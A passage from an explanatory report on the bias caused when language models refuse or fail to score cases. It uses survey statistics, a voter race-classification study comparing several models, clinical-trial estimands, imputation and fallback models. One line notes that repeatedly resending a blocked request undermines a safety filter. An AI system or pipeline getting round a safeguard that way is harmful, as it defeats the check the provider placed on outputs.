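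The employer can't calculate the covariance from its answered cases, because it doesn't know y for the unanswered ones. Researchers can calculate it only when the truth is available from another source. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) calculates it for a poll on the 2024 US presidential election, using the actual results as the truth.

### Why more data does not help

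The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out an exact version of the formula for the cases that did get an answer on a particular occasion. As *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) sets it out, the error is again a product of three quantities:

Error = correlation of R and y × √((1 − f) ÷ f) × spread of y

R is 1 for an answered case and 0 for an unanswered one, and f is the coverage. Meng calls the correlation the "data defect correlation". In the example, the correlation is about 0.35, the square root is 0.58 and the spread is 0.5. Their product is 0.10.

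The number of cases enters the formula only through f. If the employer sends a hundred times as many résumés through the same filter, the bias stays at ten percentage points while the usual margin of error shrinks to a tenth of its size. The employer becomes more confident in the same wrong figure, which Meng calls the big data paradox.

The square root shrinks as coverage grows, from about 10 at 1% coverage to 1 at 50% and 0.33 at 90%. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) puts the correlation between being in the survey data and voting for Donald Trump in 2016 at about −0.005. In a survey that reached 1% of voters, that correlation would make the estimate of Trump's share about 2.5 points too low. At 90% coverage, the error would be less than a tenth of a point. Most scoring pipelines answer far more than 1% of cases, so the same correlation would bias their results much less than a poll's. But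 a filter that reacts to the content of a résumé may well produce a much stronger correlation.

### Why a low refusal rate is not enough

The same error can also be written in terms of the cases that are missing:

Error = share missing × (mean of answered cases − mean of missing cases)

In the example, a quarter of the marks are missing. The answered applicants average 0.60 and the missing ones 0.20, so the error is 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10. An employer that knows only its refusal rate has the first factor and not the second. Suppose it compares two models that give scores from 0 to 100:

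| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share missing | 5% | 40% |
| Missing applicants' average, compared with the answered ones | 30 points higher | 1 point higher |
| Error in the overall average | 1.5 points too low | 0.4 points too low |

Model A leaves far fewer gaps but gives the worse average.

The evidence has not supported treating the response rate as a summary of a survey's quality, as survey researchers once did. *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013), by the National Research Council, a US scientific advisory body, describes a 2008 compilation of 59 specialised studies in which Robert Groves and Emilia Peytcheva found very little correlation between the nonresponse rate and the bias. In another comparison, a quick survey with a 25% response rate and a slower one with 50% gave statistically indistinguishable results on 77 of 84 measures.

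Volunteering is one of the exceptions because people who volunteer are also more likely to answer surveys, so surveys with low response rates exaggerate how common volunteering is. This difference also appears within demographic groups, so weighting the groups correctly does not remove the bias. By contrast, the review describes an adult education survey in which women answered more often than men, and weighting by sex solved the problem.

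Getting more answers can make a result less accurate. Suppose an employer has equal numbers of guard and warehouse applicants, and a model scores a random 60% of each group. If guard applicants average 70 and warehouse applicants average 50, the average among scored applicants is 60, which is correct. The employer then rewrites its prompt, and the model scores 95% of warehouse applicants but still 60% of guard applicants. Coverage rises from 60% to 77.5%, but the average falls to 57.7.

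A very low refusal rate limits the error in an overall figure. If 2% of the marks are missing, the reported share of qualified applicants can be wrong by at most two percentage points. But if the characteristic is rare, even that error can be large relative to the true figure. Suppose 30 of 1,000 applicants hold a firearms licence and a filter blocks 20 of them. The employer would find 10 licence holders among 980 applicants, or about 1%, when the true figure is 3%. The error can also be larger within smaller groups. If all 20 missing applicants belong to a group of 100, that group's refusal rate is 20%.

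The size of the bias also depends on the question, so the same missing answers can bias one statistic much more than another. The National Research Council stresses that nonresponse bias is a property of a particular estimate, not of a survey as a whole. *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a statistical model of who answers. Correcting for nonresponse substantially changed the results for a few measures of attitudes but hardly changed them for most others.

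### A test on North Carolina voters

Researchers studying who gets hired, elected or cited often have a list of names with no record of race, so they use software to guess it. Pipal and colleagues tested how well this works on the North Carolina voters described earlier, who had stated their own race when registering. The sample contained 5,000 White, 5,000 Black, 5,000 Hispanic and 2,998 Asian voters, and 2,000 who gave another answer. Three language models and several older tools classified every name. The team also had nearly every voter's party registration and age, so they could compare results based on a model's labels with the true results.

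The table covers the 17,998 voters in the four main groups:

| Tool | Coverage | Conditional accuracy | Total accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.5% | 89.3% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.7% | 78.6% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.6% | 73.5% | 70.3% |
| pyethnicity | 100% | 78.5% | 78.5% |
| WRU, with neighbourhood data | 99.6% | 74.1% | 73.8% |

Pyethnicity is a small neural network trained on voter files, and WRU combines census figures on surnames with the make-up of the voter's neighbourhood. Haiku had the highest conditional accuracy, which counts only the voters a tool labelled, so a comparison on that measure alone would favour it. But Haiku gave the right label to the smallest share of all voters. The shortfall was worst for Black voters. Haiku left three-quarters of them without a label, so although it was right about 67.2% of those it labelled, it correctly identified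 only 16.8% of all Black voters.

### Comparing tools on the same cases

Haiku's 89.3% and pyethnicity's 78.5% come from different sets of voters, because Haiku could skip the hard names and pyethnicity had to label every name. Pipal and colleagues made the comparison fairer in two ways.

They first scored both tools on the 9,088 voters that both had labelled. Pyethnicity labelled 90.0% of them correctly and Haiku 89.3%, so Haiku went from leading by nearly 11 points to trailing by just under one. They then let pyethnicity skip names too, keeping only the voters it was most confident about, up to the number Haiku had labelled. On this half of the voters, pyethnicity was right 94.1% of the time.

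On the voters that both tools labelled, Haiku was still 6.5 points more accurate than WRU with neighbourhood data. Pyethnicity also had an advantage in this test because it was trained on similar records. A smaller test used 300 authors cited in political science journals, whose race a research assistant had judged from public profiles. Pyethnicity agreed with the assistant on 71.0% of authors, and Haiku agreed on 89.5% of those it labelled. That gap is also hard to interpret, because Haiku skipped about a third of the authors and the sample contained many deliberately difficult cases.

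A third test, on the gender of 10,000 Chinese given names written in the Latin alphabet, showed the effect of selective answering even more clearly. Haiku labelled only 8.2% of the names and matched the more common gender for 85.1% of those. Genderize.io, a commercial service, labelled 79.3% and matched 70.4% of those. On the 735 names that both labelled, each matched 85.4%. Gemini still matched more often than Genderize.io on the names those two both labelled, 87.7% to 80.9%.

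If one supplier's model answers 80% of test résumés and another's answers all of them, an employer should compare the two on the résumés that both answered. If the second model gives confidence scores, the employer can also compare the first model's answers with the 80% of the second model's answers that have the highest scores.

### Separating wrong labels from missing ones

The formulas above assume that every recorded answer is correct. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a response to a debate about large surveys on COVID-19, points out that Meng's formula does not directly apply when the answers contain errors. Labels from a language model contain errors, so a result can be wrong because of which voters have labels, because some labels are wrong, or both.

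For example, Black voters make up 25% of the sample, but only 9.7% of the labels Haiku gave were "Black". The covariance formula gives the part of this error that comes from missing labels. Let y be 1 for a Black voter and 0 for anyone else. Haiku gave a label to 25% of Black voters and 49% of the whole sample, so the covariance is 0.25 × 0.25 − 0.49 × 0.25 = −0.06. Dividing by 0.49 gives a bias of about −12 points. Black voters made up only about 13% of the voters Haiku labelled, so the estimate would have been about 13% even if every label had been correct. The remaining three points come from wrong labels, mostly Black voters whom Haiku labelled White.

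Pipal and colleagues split the bias in the same way for differences between groups. They calculated each difference three times: for everyone using the true races, for the labelled voters using the true races, and for the labelled voters using the model's labels. Then:

Total bias = (result from the model's labels − result from true races, labelled voters only) + (result from true races, labelled voters only − result from true races, everyone)

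The first bracket is the bias from misclassification, because only the labels change and the voters stay the same. The second bracket uses only correct labels and changes which voters are included, so it is the bias from selection. The split is exact and needs no assumptions, because the middle result cancels when the brackets are added. But it requires knowing everyone's true race, which is why the researchers used a voter file.

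For the difference in average age between White and Black voters, the three results were:

| Voters included | Source of race | White voters older by |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Voters' own statements | 4.3 years |
| Only those Haiku labelled | Voters' own statements | 8.7 years |
| Only those Haiku labelled | Haiku | 10.3 years |

Haiku's labels overstated the age gap by 6.0 years, with a 95% interval from 4.7 to 7.4. Selection caused 4.4 years of this error and misclassification the other 1.6. Haiku's error in the age gap was the largest of all the methods Pipal and colleagues compared, although its conditional accuracy was the highest.

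Most of the selection effect came from the "Unknown" answers. Black voters averaged 50.1 years old, but those for whom Haiku answered "Unknown" averaged 55.0, so leaving them out made Black voters look younger than they are. The Black voters whom Haiku explicitly refused to classify averaged 47.5, so leaving them out slightly offset this effect. The quarter of Black voters who received a label must have averaged about 46. This may be because distinctive first names are more common among younger Black voters, which would make their race easier to guess. The study's results are consistent with this explanation but cannot confirm it.

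Weighting by race would correct the number of Black voters, but those in the sample would still be too young, so it fails here for the same reason as in the volunteering surveys.

Party registration gave a different result. In the sample, 73.3% of Black voters and 20.4% of White voters were registered Democrats, a gap of 52.9 points. Haiku's labels gave a gap of 33.8 points. Selection accounted for only about 4 of the 19 missing points. Among Black voters without labels, 74.0% were Democrats, barely more than the 73.3% of all Black voters. Most of the shortfall came from misclassification. When a tool labels some Black voters as White, the share of Democrats in the group labeled White rises, and the two groups look more alike. Taking the labels at face value made the gap too small for every tool, by 36% for Haiku, which had the smallest error, and by up to 65% for the others.

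The same missing labels doubled the age gap but barely changed the registration gap, so a researcher who checked only the registration gap would not have noticed the distortion in the age gap.

### Filling the gaps with a second tool

Pipal and colleagues also tried a fallback, using pyethnicity's label wherever Haiku gave none. Every voter then had a label, so no selection bias remained:

| | Truth | Haiku alone | Haiku, then pyethnicity | pyethnicity alone |
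|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black share of sample | 25.0% | 9.7% | 21.2% | 22.2% |
| Gap in age | 4.3 years | 10.3 years | 4.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Gap in Democratic registration | 52.9 points | 33.8 points | 26.7 points | 27.2 points |

The fallback greatly improved the first two results but made the third worse. Haiku's labels were already fairly accurate and had little selection bias on party registration, while the thousands of labels added from pyethnicity were less accurate. In all 500 redraws of the sample, the combined labels gave an estimate further from the true registration gap than Haiku's labels alone.

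The excellent result for age was also partly luck. Mixing up White and Black voters should make their average ages look more similar. The researchers' figures imply that the combination would have given a gap of only about 1.4 years if its labelling errors had been unrelated to age. However, the voters it labelled Black were about two years younger than expected, and those it labelled White were about one year older. This widened the gap by nearly as much as the mix-ups narrowed it, but the two effects might not cancel out in another state.

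Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, found a more extreme case of errors cancelling. A small open-weight model called Zephyr labelled 43.0% of a set of tweets as hate speech, which was exactly the true share. But it missed 31.6% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 23.9% of the harmless ones. An employer that checks only its totals could miss errors this large, even though they would matter a great deal to individual applicants.

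The fallback also did not make individual labels more accurate than pyethnicity's own. The combination labelled 78.1% of voters correctly, compared with 78.5% for pyethnicity alone. Pyethnicity was correct for 90.0% of the voters Haiku labelled but only 66.6% of those it left out, so Haiku had mostly labelled names that pyethnicity already got right. Where pyethnicity was wrong, Haiku labelled 23.3% of names, and only 11.4% of those labels were correct. In a population with the racial mix of the United States, the combination reached 83.5% accuracy, compared with 83.4% for pyethnicity alone. It would have reached 86.8% if Haiku's gaps had been unrelated to how difficult the names were to label.

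A missing label is itself evidence about a voter's race. Pipal and colleagues started with each voter's probability of belonging to each race, based on surname and neighbourhood, and updated it according to Haiku's answer or the type of gap. For the update, they used voters whose race was on record to learn how often Haiku gives each answer for each race. The most likely race was then correct for 78.3% of voters, up from 74.1%.

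The best estimates of the registration gap came from BIRDiE, a statistical method that doesn't use a language model. It uses the same surname and neighbourhood probabilities, but estimates race and party together instead of giving each voter a single label. Its main versions came within 3 points of the true gap of 52.9 points, and the closest estimate was 54.1. Adding the language models' answers did not demonstrably improve the estimates. An employer that wants to know about a group may therefore be better off using a method like this than paying for better labels for individuals.

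### Limits of the voter study

The study covers one state, North Carolina, and two outcomes, age and party registration. Pipal and colleagues present the sizes of the biases as proof that selection bias can occur, not as general estimates. The sample also had equal numbers of White, Black and Hispanic voters, unlike the state. When the researchers weighted the sample to match the state's actual voters, Haiku's error in the age gap grew from 6.0 to 7.4 years, so the balanced sample did not create the problem.

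Only Haiku 4.5 showed large selection bias. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen labelled nearly everyone, and their missing labels changed the age gap by about three months at most. The researchers queried Haiku and Gemini in March 2026, and newer versions have since replaced both. A newer model could leave fewer people unlabelled, or different people.

The voter file is public, so the models' training data might have included some of these people's records. The researchers checked this with 675 voters who had registered after Haiku's training data ended. Haiku's labels for these voters were correct 81.5% of the time, compared with 82.6% for earlier registrants, so memorised records probably do not explain its accuracy.

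The prompt was also unusual because it described the task as classifying academic authors, even when the names belonged to voters, and offered "Unknown" as an answer. Since Haiku's coverage depends heavily on the wording, another prompt could have produced different gaps and a different bias. Safety training may also discourage guessing a named person's race more strongly than scoring a résumé, so Haiku's 50.5% coverage is a poor guide to how many applicants an employer would lose.

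## Filling the gap with a default or an estimate

Dropping unanswered cases can distort a result, so many employers and researchers fill the gaps instead. They might enter a zero, an average, an earlier score or a statistical estimate. The reasonable choice depends on what the number is for, and statisticians who run clinical trials now define that purpose before they choose a method.

### What the gap stands for

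Patients in a trial may stop taking the drug, switch to another one, move away or die. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) sets common standards for drug regulators. Its *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), known as E9(R1), covers these cases and distinguishes missing data from "intercurrent events". Data are missing if they would help answer the trial's question but nobody collected them. An intercurrent event happens after treatment starts and either changes what a measurement means or makes it impossible to take.

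The National Research Council's *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010) uses AIDS trials, which track a count of immune cells, to illustrate the difference between a value that wasn't observed and one that may not exist. A patient who moves away still has a cell count, even though researchers didn't measure it. It is much less clear that a patient who has died has a count to estimate.

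A refusal can be treated either way, depending on the estimand, which is the exact quantity that the result is meant to measure. ICH lists five strategies for intercurrent events, and each has a counterpart in hiring:

| Strategy | In a trial | For a résumé that the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | Use the patient's outcome, whatever else they took | Use the final score, even if a recruiter gave it |
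| Hypothetical | Estimate the outcome without the event | Estimate the score the model would have given |
| Composite | Count the event as part of the outcome, often as a failure | Count the refusal as a failure |
| While on treatment | Use measurements up to the event | Use the marks given before a filter cut off the reply |
| Principal stratum | Study patients who would not have the event on either treatment | Study résumés that both models answer |

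When an employer is choosing between two models, it makes sense to count each refusal as a failure, because the chosen model will also refuse in use. If the employer wants to know how strong this year's applicants are, it needs the score the model would have given had it answered, because a refusal doesn't measure an applicant's strength.

"The score the model would have given" is still too vague. ICH criticizes the phrase "if the patient does not take additional medication" for the same reason, since it could mean that the medication was unavailable or that the patient didn't need it. For the former soldier, the employer could mean the score with the safety filter off, with a reworded prompt, or with the line about firearms deleted. Deleting that line might lower the score, because it removes experience relevant to working as a security guard.

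The principal stratum strategy is easier to use with models than with patients. A patient usually gets only one of the treatments, so researchers have to infer who would have had the event on the other treatment. An employer comparing two models can send every résumé to both and see which résumés get an answer from both.

### When a missing answer counts as a failure

Counting an event as a failure is easiest to defend when the event is itself a bad outcome. ICH gives the example of a patient who stops taking a drug because it is toxic. The drug has failed that patient, so nobody needs to guess what later measurements would have shown. But ICH adds that any score given for failure should reflect how little the patient benefited, so a death may need a different score from a side effect.

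Xun, Liu and colleagues (2026) applied a similar rule to language models in *JMed48k*. They tested 21 models on 12,484 questions from Japan's licensing exams for doctors, nurses and nine other health professions. They marked refusals, unreadable replies and technical errors as wrong. This gave every model the same denominator, so none could raise its score by skipping hard questions.

The rule suits an exam, but it had a large effect on another measurement in the same study. To find out how much models use images, the researchers asked 2,579 questions with their images and again without them. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini often refused when the image was missing, while the other models almost never did. The table shows how much the images raised accuracy under three rules for those refusals:

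| | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Refused without the image | 11.2% | 20.3% |
| Gain from images, refusals counted as wrong | 22.9 points | 23.1 points |
| Gain from images, refused questions dropped | 17.0 points | 12.2 points |
| Gain from images, refusals replaced by guesses | 20.1 points | 18.1 points |

For the last row, the researchers sent the refused questions again and told the models to guess. About 25% of the guesses were right, compared with about 20% expected by chance. The refusals were therefore sensible, and marking them as wrong gives the models no credit for declining to answer when they lacked the information.

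For GPT-5 mini, the measured gain from images nearly doubles depending on the rule. Counting refusals as wrong slightly exaggerates the gain, because the model would have guessed some answers correctly. Dropping the refused questions shrinks it, because those were the questions where the image mattered most. The figures imply that images raised GPT-5's score by about 45 points on the questions it refused and 17 points on the rest. Xun and colleagues think the second and third rules better reflect how the models use images, although their main results use the first.

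If a model refuses to score a job applicant, such as a former soldier, filling the gap with a zero would penalise the applicant for the model's refusal, whereas a zero in a test of the model penalises the model itself.

### Fixed defaults and averages

If the employer wants the hypothetical score, it has to estimate it. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, half applied for guard jobs and half for warehouse jobs. Their true average score is 60, and a filter has blocked 200 of the guards. The table shows the average that each method produces, first if the filter blocked strong and weak guards alike, and then if it mostly blocked the strongest:

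| Method | Blocked strong and weak alike | Mostly blocked the strongest |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the 200 guards | 57.5 | 55.3 |
| Give each of them 0 | 46.0 | 44.2 |
| Give each of them 50 | 56.0 | 54.2 |
| Give each the average of all scored applicants | 57.5 | 55.3 |
| Give each the average of scored guards | 60.0 | 57.0 |
| Weight the scored applicants by job | 60.0 | 57.0 |
| Multiple imputation using the job | about 60 | about 57 |

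An analyst who fills in a fixed default assumes that the missing scores average that number. This is seldom plausible, whether a programmer chose the default or the database supplied it. Filling in the average of everyone with a score gives the same overall average as dropping the 200 guards, because adding values equal to the average does not change it.

Filling the gaps with the average of the scored guards works in the first column because those guards are typical of all guards, but it still distorts other results. Suppose guards' scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. If 200 of the 500 guards all get exactly 70, the standard deviation falls to about 7.7, so the guards look more alike than they are. Standard software will also treat the 200 filled-in scores as real and report too small a margin of error.

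In the second column, the last three methods are each off by three points because they adjust only for the job. ICH recommends checking how wrong an analyst's assumptions can be before the conclusion changes, for example with a tipping point analysis.

### Carrying the last value forward

Some systems score the same person repeatedly. A hospital might have a model rate the urgency of each waiting patient every hour and, if the model refuses, keep the last rating. This assumes that the patient's condition hasn't changed. But a change could cause the refusal. For example, a new note about an overdose might mean the case is more urgent and also trigger a safety filter.

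Trial statisticians call this method last observation carried forward, and they once used it widely for patients who dropped out. It was simple, but according to the National Research Council, it could make a new drug look better than it was, contrary to what many believed.

Suppose every patient with a disease loses 12 points on a memory test over a year, and a new drug does nothing to slow the loss. Everyone on the placebo completes the trial, but half of those on the drug quit after three months because of side effects, having lost 3 points. If the analyst carries their three-month scores forward to the end of the year, the average loss is 12 points on the placebo and 7.5 on the drug. The drug appears to slow the disease by more than a third because its side effects made patients quit.

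Carrying the last value forward assumes that patients who leave stop changing, even if similar patients who stay continue to get worse. Many users thought the method was valid if data were missing at random (MAR), but under MAR, patients who leave would on average have gone on to do as well as similar patients who stayed. The method also treats the old value as certain, which can make the results look too precise.

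The National Research Council recommended that trials not use the method as their main approach unless its assumptions are scientifically justified, and said that better alternatives exist in nearly all cases. Reusing an hourly urgency rating probably fails that test. Reusing an old score is easier to justify for something that changes slowly, such as a warehouse worker's qualifications, if neither the résumé nor the scoring model has changed.

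### Adding a flag for missing values

A program that uses the model's score as one of several inputs can also receive a flag, a column that equals 1 if the score is missing and 0 otherwise. The program fills the empty cell with any constant and learns from past cases how much to adjust its prediction when the flag is 1. For example, if it predicts who will pass an interview, and past applicants without a score passed as often as those who scored 65, it will treat a new applicant without a score much like one who scored 65.

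This works well if gaps keep occurring for the same reasons. If the provider changes its filter, the flag will cover different people, and the old adjustment may be wrong for them. The past data can also be misleading. If the employer used to reject everyone without a score, a program trained on those decisions will learn that a missing score predicts rejection.

A separate code for each cause, as in the record described earlier, works better than a single flag because the program can learn a different adjustment for each code if it has enough past cases.

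### Weighting the answered cases

Instead of inventing scores, an analyst can give more weight to answered cases of a kind that often goes unanswered. If p is an applicant's chance of getting a score, each scored applicant counts 1/p times:

Average ≈ sum of (score ÷ p) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ p)

This is inverse-probability weighting. In the example, 300 of the 500 guards have scores, so p is 0.6 and each scored guard counts as about 1.67 guards, for a total of 500. Every warehouse applicant has a score and counts once, so each job's share of the weighted total matches its share of all applicants.

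The analyst usually has to estimate p, often with a logistic regression like the one used earlier to look for the causes of gaps. If that model is wrong, the weights are wrong too. The method also needs overlap, and a very small p produces a very large weight. The National Research Council suggests grouping applicants with a similar p and using each group's response rate, which keeps the weights within limits.

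An analyst can also combine weights with estimates. Dell and Rambachan do this for data that a model has labelled, using a sample that people have checked. If each case had the same chance of being in that sample, the formula is:

Corrected average = average of the estimates + average of (true value − estimate) in the checked sample

If some cases were more likely than others to be checked, each difference gets a weight of 1 divided by that chance.

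This can correct the second column of the table. The employer first estimates that each of the 200 missing guards would have scored 64, the average of the scored guards. Recruiters then score a random sample of 30 of the 200, who average 79. That is 15 points above the estimate, so the employer adds 15 to the average for the missing guards, which raises the overall average from 57 to 60. If the missing scores vary by about 10 points, a sample of 30 estimates the overall average to within about 0.7 points.

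The correction works even if the original estimates are poor, because the sample measures how wrong they are. Better estimates make the result more precise. However, the recruiters have to mark on the same scale as the model and, as before, can't skip any résumés.

### Multiple imputation

Filling each gap with one number hides the uncertainty about that number. In multiple imputation, the analyst makes several copies of the data and fills each gap with a different plausible value in each copy. Suppose the scored guards average 70 and vary by about 10 points. The software might give the former soldier 74 in one copy, 61 in the next and 83 in a third. The analyst calculates the result in each copy and averages the results.

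Rubin worked out how uncertain the combined result is:

T = W + (1 + 1/m)B

T is the total variance of the result, and its square root is the standard error. The other terms are:

- W is the variance within each copy, averaged over the copies. It is the ordinary uncertainty that comes from having a limited number of people, calculated as if nothing were missing. The textbook section *Why and when multiple imputation works* writes it as Ū.
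- B is the variance of the results between copies. It is large when the answer depends heavily on which values the software happened to draw.
- m is the number of copies. The extra B/m allows for the fact that a handful of copies gives only a rough average.

Suppose the employer wants the average score of guards in general and treats its 500 guard applicants as a sample of them. It makes five copies, in which the guards average 69.6, 70.2, 70.1, 69.7 and 70.4. The combined estimate is 70.0. The variance within each copy is about 10² ÷ 500 = 0.20, and the variance between the five averages is 0.115. So:

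T = 0.20 + (1 + 1/5) × 0.115 = 0.338

The standard error is √0.338, or 0.58 points. The 300 real scores alone give 10 ÷ √300, which is also 0.58. The two match because filling in the other 200 scores added no information about the average, and Rubin's rule accounts for this. If the employer had given all 200 guards a score of 70, standard software would have reported a standard error of only 0.35.

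Missing data accounts for (1 + 1/m)B ÷ T of the variance, or 41% here. When that share is above 50%, how the analyst filled the gaps affects the result more than the rest of the analysis does, according to *Why and when multiple imputation works*. Analysts traditionally made 3, 5 or 10 copies, but the current advice is to make more, such as 50, according to the same source.

Multiple imputation can give a more accurate result than the 300 real scores alone if the analyst knows more about the guards whose scores are missing, because it can draw on details that the final analysis does not use. The National Research Council gives the example of an HIV study with missing immune-cell counts. Patients' viral loads can help to predict those counts, even if the final analysis covers only cell counts. Similarly, an employer that records years of firearms experience can use it to fill in the guards'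 missing scores. If some experienced guards have scores, this could remove much of the three-point error in the table.

The draws also have to reflect all of the uncertainty. The average of the scored guards is only an estimate. Good software therefore varies that average from copy to copy before it draws the individual scores, because otherwise B comes out too small.

### Effects on fairness between groups

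A method that gives a good overall average can still treat groups differently. Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, and 20 people in each would score high enough for an interview. The model scores 95 people in group A and 70 in group B, and the gaps are unrelated to ability. The employer then fills the gaps in one of two ways:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would have earned an interview | 20 | 20 |
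| Interviews if gaps get the average score | 19 | 14 |
| Interviews if gaps get random plausible scores | about 20 | about 20 |

The average is below the cutoff, so nobody whose missing score is replaced with it gets an interview. Group B loses six interviews this way, and group A loses one. Using random draws instead makes the interview rates equal again, but about six people in group B then get interviews essentially by chance, and on average only about one of the six would have earned an interview.

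Many fairness audits would miss this because they compare only the rate of good outcomes in each group, a measure called demographic parity. *The influence of missing data mechanisms and simple missing data handling techniques* (2025) describes an earlier study that used only this measure on six standard datasets and concluded that records with missing values were fairer than the rest. The 2025 paper objects that those records might contain more people, in both groups, who rarely get a good outcome. If a system rejects nearly everyone, the groups' rates will be close together, so close rates don't show that applicants are treated well.

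The same paper summarises other research on how imputation affects fairness. Zhang and Long (2021) found that fairness depended on why the data were missing, and that it traded off against accuracy. Wang and Singh (2021) gave different weights to records with missing values. This reduced the harm to fairness and slightly reduced accuracy when data were "missing at random" or "missing not at random". Another analysis found that the effect of an imputation method depended on which prediction algorithm followed it, so an employer can't assume a method that was fair in one system will be fair in another.

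Wang and Singh studied missing inputs, such as blanks on a form, and a filter's refusals may follow different patterns. An employer can test its own system by hiding some known scores in the same pattern as its real gaps, filling them in, and comparing the errors and interview rates for each group. This test shows how well the method recovers scores like those the employer already has, so it cannot detect a filter that blocks unusually strong or weak applicants.

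### A group's average and one person's score

Even a perfect estimate for a group can be useless for choosing individuals from it. In the version of the example where the filter blocked strong and weak guards alike, the employer wants a shortlist of the fifty highest scorers. If scores within each job form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, nearly all of the top fifty are guards, so about one guard in ten belongs on the list, including about 20 of the 200 guards without scores.

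If the employer gives all 200 a score of 70, its estimate of the overall average is exactly right, but none of the 200 makes the shortlist. If it uses random draws, as in multiple imputation, about 20 make the shortlist, which is the right number. But the draws use nothing from the résumés except the job, so only about two of those 20 belong there.

*Why and when multiple imputation works* defines the method's goal as estimating a population quantity, such as average income, with an accurate margin of error. The imputed individual values are only a step in that calculation and were never meant to identify those people. Weighting has a practical advantage here because it never produces a score for the former soldier, so no later program can treat an imputed score as a real assessment.

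Dong and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, draw a related distinction between valid predictions, which measure something well, and legitimate ones, which deserve authority over the person concerned. Guessing people's gender from their names can help researchers detect discrimination against women, but the guess should not override what a person says about their own gender. They therefore accept such guesses only when they help to fight discrimination in a way that other reasonable methods cannot, and when researchers keep the harm as small as possible.

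The same estimates can be used to measure disparities between groups or to target individuals. In 2013 a US regulator estimated borrowers' race from surnames and addresses to detect racial disparities in car loans. A company could use such estimates to choose who sees an advertisement.

The distinction still applies to hiring, although their argument is about identity and a résumé score is not part of who someone is. An employer can reasonably use filled-in scores to report that this year's guards averaged about 70. But it would be hard to tell the former soldier, "We rejected you because other guards with your years of experience scored 58." If the employer filled the gap with the average for the applicant's ethnic group, it would be scoring that person by ethnicity, even if the average was accurate.

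The model's own score takes into account the applicant's résumé, though it is arguably also a prediction based on other people, since the model learned from their text. An estimate based on job and years of experience gives the same number to the best and worst guards who have worked equally long.

A filled-in score is easier to defend if it only sets the order in which a recruiter reads the résumés the model didn't score. A bad estimate then only makes an applicant wait longer, as long as the recruiter reads all of those résumés before the jobs are filled.

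## Asking again, switching models or sending the case to a person

An estimate based on other guards can't show whether the former soldier would be good at the job, so the employer needs to have the soldier's own résumé assessed. The employer can ask the same model again, try a different model, or give the résumé to a recruiter. Which option is likely to work depends on why the score is missing.

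### Retrying the same model

A request that failed because of a timeout or a busy server will often succeed a moment later. Programs usually wait longer before each new attempt to avoid adding to the server's load. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, retries temporary failures up to ten times in this way before it shows an error. If one call in five fails at random, only one case in 125 still has no answer after three attempts, but all three can fail during an outage that lasts an hour.

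Retrying seldom helps with a refusal, so Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* recommends a different model. Together with the company's other guidance, it gives a remedy for each of these causes:

| Why there is no usable answer | Documented remedy |
|---|---|
| Temporary failure | Wait, then ask the same model again |
| Reply reached the length limit | Raise the limit or let the model continue |
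| Classifier block, in most categories | Send the request to a fallback model |
| Prompt asked for the model's internal reasoning | Change the prompt, since Anthropic recommends no fallback |

An employer should set the number of attempts in advance. A program that resends a blocked request until it gets a reply undermines the safeguard. The score it gets may also be unusually high, as with the soldier's five calls.

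### What surveys learned from asking again

Survey researchers also go back to people who refused, which they call refusal conversion. AAPOR (2014), a task force report, gives a typical success rate of about 10% to 30% for landline telephone surveys. Refusal conversion can work because the first refusal often wasn't a considered decision. Typically, more than half of the people counted as refusing by telephone simply hung up, and the person who refused may not have been the one the researchers wanted to interview. By contrast, when a pipeline sends a model an identical request again, the result can differ only by chance.

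Switching to another model is more like sending a different interviewer. The task force describes one training scheme in which interviewers never call back the people who refused them.

People who first refuse a survey and are later persuaded to take part give less complete answers. They leave more questions blank, and in one time-diary survey they reported fewer activities than other respondents. But in three studies that checked answers against records, AAPOR found no evidence that their answers were less accurate. An employer that tests a fallback model should check completeness and accuracy separately, because a model can leave some fields empty and still fill in the rest correctly.

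Adding converted refusers usually changed a survey's overall averages very little, partly because they generally made up less than a quarter of the respondents. The task force warns that the effect on subgroups could be larger. Similarly, if a pipeline uses a fallback model to score 20 of 1,000 applicants, raising those scores by ten points raises the overall average by only 0.2 but could get several of the 20 an interview.

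The task force does not recommend trying more than once to persuade someone who has refused, because people have a right to refuse. That reason doesn't apply to software, and the applicant would probably welcome another attempt.

### Fallback models

Anthropic can handle the switch to another model itself. If an employer turns on this setting and a safety classifier declines a request, Anthropic sends the same request to another Claude model and returns a single reply. The employer can let Anthropic choose the model based on the category of refusal, or name up to three models to try in order. If every model declines, the employer receives a refusal.

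Only a decision by a safety classifier triggers this fallback. If the first model is overloaded or the employer has exceeded its request limit, Anthropic returns the error without trying another model. A refusal that the model writes as ordinary text, like the one about the former soldier, doesn't trigger the fallback either. The employer's own software has to detect it and send the résumé elsewhere.

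Anthropic's fallback also doesn't work with its batch service, which an employer might use to score thousands of résumés overnight. If the model refuses to score a résumé, the result is still labelled "succeeded", with a stop reason of "refusal". The employer has to collect these cases and resubmit them to another model.

If the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its request limit, Anthropic skips it and returns the first model's refusal, with the name of a model to try directly. Refusals may therefore become more common at busy times. For example, a résumé that triggers the filter just before the deadline could get no score, even though the fallback scored a similar one on a quiet day. Trying the fallback again later could help, so the log should show when it didn't run.

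Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) warn in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that any analysis based on the model the customer requested, instead of the one named in the reply, will be wrong whenever a fallback answers. An employer that checked its main model's accuracy this way would mix in the fallback model's scores.

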